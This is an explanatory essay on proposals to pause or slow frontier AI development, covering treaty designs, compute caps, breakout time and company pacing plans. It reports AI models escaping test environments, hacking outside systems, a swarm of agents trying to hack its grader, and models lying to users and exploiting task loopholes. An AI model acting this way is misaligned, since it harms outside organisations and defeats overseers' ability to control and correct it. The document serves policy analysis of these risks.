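# Pausing frontier AI development: what a pause would be for, and whether human fallibility is the real problem

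## What a pause would stop, and how the idea developed

A pause in frontier AI development is a halt to making the most capable general-purpose AI systems more capable, for a fixed time or until a stated condition is met. Most proposals leave existing systems in use. "Frontier" means whatever is most capable at the time. In March 2023, when campaigners first put the idea of a pause to a wide public, the frontier was GPT-4, made by the American company OpenAI. Since then, researchers, legislators in Washington and London, and the heads of several AI companies have called for some kind of halt or slowdown, but they mean quite different things by it.

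### How a model becomes more capable

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers. During training, computers repeatedly adjust those numbers until the model predicts its training data well. The first stage, pretraining, uses vast amounts of text and other material. Developers have three main ways to get a better model from this process.

They can use more training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, says in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that most researchers treat this total as a good proxy for a model's power. The proxy is rough, but an inspector can count chips far more easily than measure intelligence, so many proposals cap compute.

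They can also find better algorithms, which get the same result from fewer operations. The two gains multiply. Suppose a law limits every training run to C operations while algorithms become twice as efficient each year. After t years, a run at the legal limit achieves what would have taken C × 2^t operations at the start, which is eight times the cap after three years and about a thousand times after ten. The doubling rate is only an illustration, but at any steady rate of improvement, a fixed cap slows the growth of capability without stopping it. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, his 2023 summary of an early debate about pausing, that sooner or later someone could train a cutting-edge model on a laptop.

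The last route is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, so that progress speeds itself up. By June 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing 80% of the company's code and proposing research directions, according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. While people do the research, the supply of good researchers limits its speed. Once AI does it, each better model is also a better researcher, and the company can run many copies. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, concedes that the size of this effect is hard to predict and warns that capabilities could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems.

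### What a pause could act on

The most obvious thing to pause is large training runs. A government would ban runs that use more than a set number of computing operations, and would either leave smaller models alone or regulate them more lightly. Participants in the 2023 debate mostly had this kind of pause in mind. To enforce it, states would monitor high-performance chips at home and refuse to export them to countries that hadn't joined the agreement.

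A government can also restrict hardware. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal moratorium on AI data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). This approach is less targeted, since data centres also run the models that people already use. Research is harder to police than hardware because people can think of new algorithms anywhere, though research done by AI still needs chips.

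Limits on release, the mildest option, let a company build what it likes but require approval before it puts the result on the market. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* Kahn (2026) reported that during testing in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, whose site developers use to share code. No customer was involved, and a rule about release alone would not have prevented the incident.

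### Superintelligence, alignment and oversight

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that roughly equals people across the board. The border between the two is vague, but a law has to draw it somewhere. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a September 2026 bill, counts as superintelligent any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Read literally, "match" includes AGI. That is no longer a remote worry, because on the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

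Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the aims its builders intend. The alignment target is the person, group, set of values or theory they want it to follow. Oversight means people checking what an AI does and correcting it, with or without the help of other AI. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI said it would more closely monitor the step-by-step reasoning its models write out during training and testing, and would make its test environments harder to escape. Such measures give people a chance to catch a model when alignment has failed, but they don't change what it is aiming at.

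### The kinds of pause

Everyone in the debate that Alexander summarised thought AI was dangerous, but they could not agree on what "pause" meant. One of them, David Manheim, later concluded that many opponents had been arguing against something the supporters were not proposing.

A fixed-term pause ends on a set date. Alexander calls the basic version a "simple pause" and reports that the organisers could find nobody to defend it, even though many participants had signed a letter asking for one. Companies might need more than six months to prepare for their next large training run anyway, in which case a six-month halt would change nothing. It might even do harm through what he calls compute overhang, in which chips keep improving during the halt and companies use all of that improvement at once when it ends. Progress would then come in a jump rather than gradually, with less time to find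 faults in weaker systems. The benefit would be some extra months for alignment research.

A "surgical pause" is timed to make a pause of a given length more useful. Alignment researchers learn more from advanced models than from primitive ones, so its supporters would wait until just before dangerous AI arrives. They would then pause for slightly less time than their lead over less careful rivals, so a two-year lead would allow a pause of just under two years. But when the time comes, nobody may know how close dangerous AI is or how long the lead is.

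A conditional pause starts or ends when a test is met, rather than on a set date. The test may determine when the pause starts. Anthropic promised in 2023 to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the technology advanced faster than its safeguards, and OpenAI and Meta made similar promises in 2025. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes all three promises and complains that none of the companies has done much to honour them. A pause may also have an exit condition, which is something people must achieve before they loosen or lift the limits. Manheim's "regulatory pause" has a modest one, since it would last only until governments had set up an agency to vet frontier models.

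An indefinite pause has no end date and no agreed test for when to lift it. Alexander doubted that even a "total stop" could hold for more than a few decades, because chips and algorithms would keep improving and some countries would refuse to take part. A permanent ban is meant never to end. One law can combine several kinds of pause. Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules.

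Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it. Companies would still train new models, but less often or in smaller steps. People often count it as a pause in public debate, but someone who supports pacing may well oppose every kind of halt described above.

### From the 2023 letter to the autumn of 2026

The public history starts on 22 March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the halt to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared, externally audited safety protocols that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers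 and policymakers were also to speed up work on measures including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research.

Six months was too short for all that, as the Future of Life Institute acknowledged nine days later. It hoped that competing companies would use the break to coordinate, and that the proposal would build political will for the rest. It cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent, where scientists who had halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them.

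The letter drew 31,810 signatures, and UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, used it to press governments on its ethical principles for AI. The leading laboratories kept training larger models. Alexander thought the letter was such a diluted compromise that nobody fully believed in it, and that people had signed to show support for stronger or weaker positions behind it. That seems fair, since the letter combined a six-month halt with institution-building that would take several years.

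The institute's next large effort had a narrower target and no fixed end date. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), released on 22 October, called for a prohibition on superintelligence alone until there was scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. Almost 65,000 people had signed when the Future of Life Institute's newsletter covered it, among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The count has since passed 134,000.

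In 2026 the companies themselves took up the subject. Anthropic wrote in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, and in mid-August some of its largest runs were still on hold, according to Kahn. OpenAI acted alone, in response to a specific security failure, and could resume when it chose. In the staff statement, also from July, the signatories asked the US government to help develop the tools for pacing.

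On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026). Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon publicly agreed with Amodei.

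Legislators proposed bans in the same weeks. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, which the government does not support (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In the United States, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their own bill on 23 September. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) judged it unlikely to pass Congress. President Trump had told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

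### Where AI capability stands

AI systems improved quickly during this period. In June 2026, Amodei said in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models which could barely write a sensible line of code four years earlier now wrote most of the software at the leading AI companies. In July, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, commenting on *Pacing the Frontier*, spoke of superhuman software engineering and breakthroughs in frontier mathematics. In August, OpenAI disclosed that its unreleased model Astra posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's own safety framework. It released the model on 3 September. Abilities remained uneven. Kahn described an August test of 70 unfamiliar text games with hidden rules. At least one person had solved each game on a first attempt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved every game in the easiest tier but only 20% of those in the hardest, where other models solved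 less than 5%. Those scores predate Astra's release and are already old as of December 2026.

### What is the time for?

Every proposal here would give people more time, but they disagree about what that time would be for. Supporters of a prohibition want researchers to make superintelligence safe before anyone builds it, however long that takes. Amodei and the staff signatories want safeguards to keep up with growing capabilities, which calls for a slower pace and perhaps an occasional halt. Opponents, such as the AI researcher Nora Belrose in the 2023 debate, argue that the benefits of a pause would not justify its drawbacks and that it would probably backfire. Wei Dai, a cryptographer and essayist, argued in July 2026 that people are too flawed to build powerful AI, oversee it or serve as the model for it. In his view, humanity would first need time to repair its own judgement, which might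 take very long and might fail.

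## The case for stopping until superintelligence can be shown to be safe

People who want to stop frontier development outright believe that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence that would do what its makers intend, and that humanity would not get a second attempt. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, made the best-known version of this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that superintelligence made with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants an international treaty to halt development.

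In November 2025, MIRI's governance team drafted a treaty based on this argument. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using today's systems.

### The argument

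The case rests on five premises:

1. AI companies may succeed in building superintelligence soon.
2. Nobody yet knows how to align it.
3. People could not recover from a failure.
4. Nobody can tell in advance how much more training or research would produce dangerous abilities.
5. A superintelligence built by anyone, anywhere, would endanger everyone.

If all five hold, governments should stop the work early and in every country, and not let it resume until researchers can show it is safe.

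The argument depends most on its third premise. With most technologies, engineers learn from accidents and regulators tighten the rules. A carmaker can learn from crashing a test car because the cars it sells will be nearly identical. Nobody can run the equivalent test on a superintelligence. People can study and correct a mistake in a system's aims while it is too weak to overpower them, but the same mistake may be fatal once it is strong enough. Yudkowsky thinks this holds even if AI improves slowly. In an online debate, he gave the example of two dozen things changing between the weak systems and the strong ones. Researchers might notice 12 of them in weaker models and foresee another six, but the remaining six would still surprise them.

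Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accepts that people must get alignment right the first time it really matters, but disputes that earlier failures teach so little. If capabilities rise gradually and a safety method keeps working as they do, it may well work at the next step too. One critic in the same online debate guessed that three years with roughly human-level AI would make a takeover about three times less likely. Much of the disagreement about pausing is over how much people can learn from weaker systems before building stronger ones, and the only experiment that could settle it is dangerous.

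There is more direct evidence for the second premise, though it comes from systems far weaker than superintelligence. Nobody can reliably identify a model's goals from the numbers that make it up, or set those numbers to give it a chosen goal. Scher and colleagues also point to failures on easier problems. Users can still prompt models to produce things that developers have tried to prevent, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to their users. This evidence shows that current methods are unreliable, but not that they would fail fatally in a superintelligence, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that nobody could recover if they failed.

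Not all supporters of a halt think extinction is nearly certain, and the case for one doesn't depend on that. Katja Grace, a researcher who has argued for slowing AI down, led a 2023 survey of people who had published at top AI conferences. Of those who responded, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. These estimates are opinions rather than measurements, but Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance would justify a halt, since nuclear power regulators take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

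That comparison leaves out the risk that would remain after a halt. If p is the chance of catastrophe on the present course and q is the chance after a halt, the benefit of the halt depends on p − q. If researchers learned nothing useful during the halt, q would equal p and governments would have gained only a delay.

### How the draft agreement would work

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. The two countries would both have to agree to every new measure. A technical body under the council would set the detailed rules, track chips and test new models, and either country could veto its decisions.

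The central rule limits training compute, which the draft counts in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors approve it in writing, using only methods on an approved list |
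| Less than 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |

The top limit is deliberately low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the limit, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models exceeded it. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train new ones above the limit or substantially retrain old ones. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty also set limits below what countries already had, and the United States and other powers had to scrap dozens of large warships. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they limit training compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

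To enforce a limit on training, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Anyone who owned a connected group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility and let inspectors in. The threshold of 16 follows from the compute limits. Sixteen H100s, used efficiently, perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in two years. Someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could train a small model but would need about two years to train a forbidden one. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could do it in under three hours.

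Governments would therefore start with the biggest sites, which are hard to hide because of their size, heat and electricity use. Clusters of fewer than about 100 chips are difficult to find, so police would have to rely on sales records, mandatory declarations, tip-offs and sting operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The draft gives countries 120 days to gather every covered cluster into declared facilities. That deadline looks optimistic, since under a timetable in the appendix the smallest clusters would not be registered until the second year.

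New chips are easier to track because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print them.

Inspectors would then check what people were using the chips for. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so operators could connect them with cables that are fast enough to run a model but too slow to train one. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If they couldn't tell what a chip was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. Chips that securely report their own use would make inspections less intrusive, but they are probably two to five years away.

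The limits on research are the most contentious part, and Scher and colleagues say they dislike them too. They include the limits because algorithms have been improving so quickly that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in about two and a half years a single chip could do what 16 do now, and inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about 7.2, which is roughly two years' progress at once. The parties would therefore ban or closely monitor research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue.

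To enforce this, governments would have to keep track of people as well as machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Governments would also offer asylum to whistleblowers. They would probably discover a large secret project. The scheme looks weakest against small groups, because governments might not detect a handful of people trying out a new approach on ordinary computers.

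A country would have to open a site to a surprise inspection within 24 hours of the Executive Council approving it. But approval needs consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own soil. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence services to catch the other's violations, which the draft explicitly permits.

Members would first impose sanctions on a country that went ahead regardless. As a last resort, they could sabotage, seize or bomb its data centres, whether or not it had signed the agreement. A country could leave the agreement with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues could not readily find a precedent for such strict exit terms. They accept that governments could abuse the power to monitor researchers and computers, but they consider that less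 dangerous than a race, which might leave ten or fewer people in control of superintelligence.

Countries could accept these measures in stages. One possible path starts with a joint American and Chinese declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. The two governments would then set up secure lines between officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most important systems and warn each other before large training runs. Next they would test the inspection methods on each other. The caps and research bans would take effect only after that, and would stay until certain conditions were met, including years of success in alignment research.

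Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist. In mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They expect leaders to act once they understand the danger, but this is more a hope than a finding. By September 2026, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a planned meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). But Trump's speech to the United Nations that month suggested that the political will was still lacking.

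### Why not wait for human-level AI?

Developers have no reliable way of telling when the next model will be dangerous, so they might not recognise the right moment for a "surgical pause", which would allow a few more years of progress by waiting to stop until AI is about as capable as people. A government that sets its limit too low gives up some useful technology but can raise the limit later, while one that sets it too high may never get the chance to correct it.

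A halt also becomes harder to enforce with each generation of models. As long as no existing model is dangerous, inspectors only need to stop companies from training a new one. Once a dangerous model exists, anyone with a copy can run it, so inspectors have to watch how people use AI as well as how they train it. A model that can do AI research could also find algorithms efficient enough to make limits on chips useless. Companies keep buying chips, and governments may build secret data centres, which probably don't exist yet.

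When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, they thought it was not obvious that running existing models could speed up the development of superintelligence much. That view is harder to defend at the end of 2026, because AI now does so much of the leading companies' own work. Their warning about delay therefore looks well founded, and an agreement that mainly limits training may no longer be enough.

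### Breakout time

A proposal that appeared online in September 2026, shortly before the planned Trump–Xi meeting, deals with this problem by basing the limit on breakout time. The idea comes from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, whose negotiators wanted to keep Iran at least a year away from having a bomb. In AI, breakout time would be how long a skilled and well-funded team needs to get from the best permitted AI to a dangerous one, meaning one that can carry out recursive self-improvement unaided or help someone attack people with biological weapons. Governments would choose a minimum breakout time, then work backwards to the models and chips they could allow.

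The idea can be written as a formula. Let c be the permitted level of capability, d the dangerous level, N the number of chips a violator could use, and r(x, N) the speed of progress at capability x. Then the breakout time is

T(c, N) = ∫ dx / r(x, N), taken from x = c to x = d.

Because better AI speeds up AI research, r grows with x. Suppose, for illustration, that a team needs 18 months to get from 60% to 80% of the way to danger, but only six months to cover the rest. A model at 80% may be harmless in itself, but if governments permit it, inspectors have only six months to catch a cheat. Stopping at 60% gives them two years. Governments can also lengthen T by reducing N, so a country that accepted a tighter limit on chips could keep a better model.

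The target is a breakout time of two to three years, which leaves room for error in case the true figure is only one. The proposer thinks full recursive self-improvement is one to two years away at the current pace, so today's best models already break the rule. The proposer therefore suggests destroying the weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Even this would gain only six to eight months, because models that anyone can download are no further behind than that. The rest of the time would have to come from limits on chips and research.

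Breakout time has an advantage over a fixed compute cap, since it gives governments a reason to lower the limit whenever someone leaks a more efficient algorithm. But nobody can measure r the way nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, so governments would be enforcing an estimate, and they would probably argue about it. The Iran deal broke down mainly for political reasons rather than technical ones, and an AI agreement would also have to survive changes of government.

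### The American and British bills

The Sanders–Casar bill in the United States and Alex Sobel's bill in Britain are much simpler bans on superintelligence, and each would apply in only one country. The American bill defines superintelligence in two ways. One definition is based on the power to disempower humanity and is close to the MIRI draft's, which covers AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. The other is based on human-level performance and could cover AI that is far less dangerous.

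A ban based on ability is hard to follow in practice, because a company may not know what a model can do until it has trained it. By then the company may already have broken the law or caused greater harm. The American bill's pause on other advanced AI would provide some margin of safety.

Even if both bills passed, companies elsewhere could carry on. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If a deal bound only the United States and China, somebody else would probably reach the same level in a couple of years.

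### Plan A: pause now, then negotiate

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, proposed a different kind of deal. Its *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this course Plan A and offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Under Plan A, development would slow down rather than stop. Companies would publish all their AI research so that governments could see what was happening and enforce limits. Dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the leaders, and all of them would then move slowly towards superintelligence together. The United States and China would each keep the means to destroy the other's computing power, as a deterrent. The aim, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, is to spread the change over perhaps a decade "as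 opposed to just a single year". In their introduction to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, Rodriguez and Cox describe economic growth "roughly doubling every year" even during the slowdown.

The MIRI draft would ban much of the research that Plan A would publish. Publishing research makes cheating easier to spot, but it also gives every company and government the latest methods, so more of them would be able to race if the deal collapsed.

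*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, rather than waiting until 2029, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. Negotiators would then try to secure either Plan A or a full halt like the one MIRI proposes, which Lifland's forecasting group calls Plan S. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing to China. The United States would meanwhile look for other ways to slow China down.

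Lifland was replying to Amodei, who thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. They also disagree about how much the United States can achieve alone. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown in the United States alone could not be enough.

Domestic regulation might be a good place to start. *AI 2040* puts the international deal before serious domestic regulation, but *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the reverse may work better in practice. Limits on American companies would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that capping the share of computing power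 companies spend on improving capabilities at 15% would gain about a year. They would use that year to put Plan A or Plan S in place.

An immediate pause would leave negotiators less time than that. If the American lead is still about six months, Chinese companies would catch up in roughly that time. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) hopes for a worldwide halt lasting decades but still opposes asking careful companies to stop alone while others race.

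## The case for slowing down without stopping

Supporters of slowing down share the fears of those who want a halt, but they think a slower pace would give alignment research, security and oversight enough time to keep up. The best-known supporters run or work for AI companies. They know the problem firsthand, but they also stand to lose a great deal if governments choose a halt instead.

### What the employees asked for

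The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 made one request, that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that pacing would need. Competitors would overtake a company or country that slowed down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow everyone at once.

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They proposed no speed limit and did not say when anyone should use the new tools, so even someone content with the present pace could sign as insurance. That may help explain the range of signatories, who include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Some signatories wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped that companies would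 start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. He also thought the statement would help make it common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. A company that wants to slow down takes less of a risk if it knows its rivals feel the same way.

### The two events that changed Amodei's mind

Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for alignment researchers to learn much from them. He now thought it made sense, for two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test of their hacking skills.

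METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident. Amodei cites its findings and describes a swarm of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) acting as a "fanatically devoted collective". The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system grading them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that the company found out only after the break-in.

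The attack did little damage, but Amodei worries about a swarm with the same aims and more ability. He thinks that within six to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That forecast is a personal judgement, and the incident is weak evidence of how fast the danger will grow. It is much better evidence that a leading company can fail for months to notice what its models are doing together.

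Other companies besides OpenAI have had problems. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed an incident of its own, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

### Three steps

The plan in Amodei's September essay has three steps, which need not happen in strict order.

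The first step is to embed outside evaluators in every frontier company. A team, such as one from METR, would have roughly the same access as an employee. It would check whether the company was keeping its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training process. Any agreement to slow down depends on something like this, because outsiders otherwise have to take a company's word for what it is training. Amodei compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals and has since begun working with evaluators.

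Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need help from governments, since rivals that agree to hold back a product may be breaking competition law.

Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify the other side's compliance. The United States would keep its controls on exports to China in the meantime. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help the two countries contain an accident, but it would not slow AI development in either of them.

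### Why Amodei would not stop

Amodei thinks a halt is infeasible and fears that authoritarian states would get ahead. He also does not want to lose AI's benefits. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

He also believes people can build AI safely. In the November essay he rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. The risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. With the right choices, he writes, people can make the risks "very small". If Anthropic ever stopped believing this, it would stop building AI, a promise that leaves the decision to the company.

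Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", follows from this belief. A company shows that a responsible practice is possible, which puts pressure on its rivals to copy it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. The strategy works best for the company in the lead, but he concedes that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

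In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts the crucial point without arguing for it. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that good operating practice and moderate caution will be enough later on. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". If they are, spreading them doesn't justify speeding up the race. If Yudkowsky is right that some faults will appear only in systems too strong to correct, a company could follow every good practice and still fail.

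The argument about authoritarian states is weaker than it looks as a reason to prefer pacing to a pause, because a slower pace also uses up some of America's lead. Amodei answers, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to hold China back. That is sensible, but a supporter of a short pause could say the same. On this point the two sides differ over how much of the lead to give up.

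### Five principles for a law

Amodei's second essay outlines a federal law with five elements, the first four of which Lifland quotes at length:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or start using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test every frontier model.
3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
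4. Companies wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before they use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. The government paces the frontier. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

The first three principles would mainly keep the government informed. Because they cover internal use as well as release, they would apply to tests like the one in which OpenAI's models escaped. Amodei would also let the government use a defined procedure to block any release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports that power but expects bitter arguments over how to use it, because nobody can yet measure these risks well. The fifth principle has the same problem, since it requires judging how dangerous a model is and how good its safeguards are. Lifland would rather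 cap the computing power that companies use for AI research.

The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei says AI companies have used models for years to filter data and speed up calculations on their chips, and he sees nothing wrong with that. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which would build the next one, with no person involved or able to follow the process. He calls this "full RSI" and thinks any company would be unwise to attempt it. A law must draw a line somewhere between the two, and a waiting period does so without requiring officials to decide which kinds of research are too automated.

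Amodei wants states to stay free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with the law to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points.

### What a 14-day wait could change

Anthropic has begun with a much shorter wait of its own. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei calls this an experiment and may lengthen the wait. Researchers can still use older models during those 14 days, and the commitment as worded allows them to use the new one for safety work.

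How much a wait slows development depends on how often new models arrive. Suppose a company produces a frontier model every T days, and capability research stops during a wait of w days for each model. The interval grows to T + w days, so the company produces models at T/(T + w) of its former rate.

| Days between models, no wait | With a 14-day wait | Fall in pace | With a 90-day wait | Fall in pace |
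|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 104 | 13% | 180 | 50% |
| 30 | 44 | 32% | 120 | 75% |
| 14 | 28 | 50% | 104 | 87% |
| 7 | 21 | 67% | 97 | 93% |

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, according to the news site The Decoder, and had Fable 5.1 by September. That interval of about three months puts the company in the top row, where a 14-day wait makes little difference. But Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, warned in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that models that significantly raised the stakes would soon arrive every couple of weeks. At that rate, the wait would halve the pace. However fast AI research becomes, the wait would allow no more than 26 successive models a year if each helps to build the next. The rule would therefore matter more in the situation that Amodei fears than it does now.

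The table overstates the effect, because research doesn't stand still. If a new model would double the speed of research, then two weeks with the old model still produce a week's worth of progress at the new speed, and the wait costs seven days instead of 14. A company could also avoid the rule by treating each small improvement as too minor to count. Lifland's group modelled the effects in more detail and got these median delays:

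| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These figures are very uncertain, and the estimates for the longer wait also rest on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Lifland still thinks a few months is far too little, though he considers the short wait useful practice.

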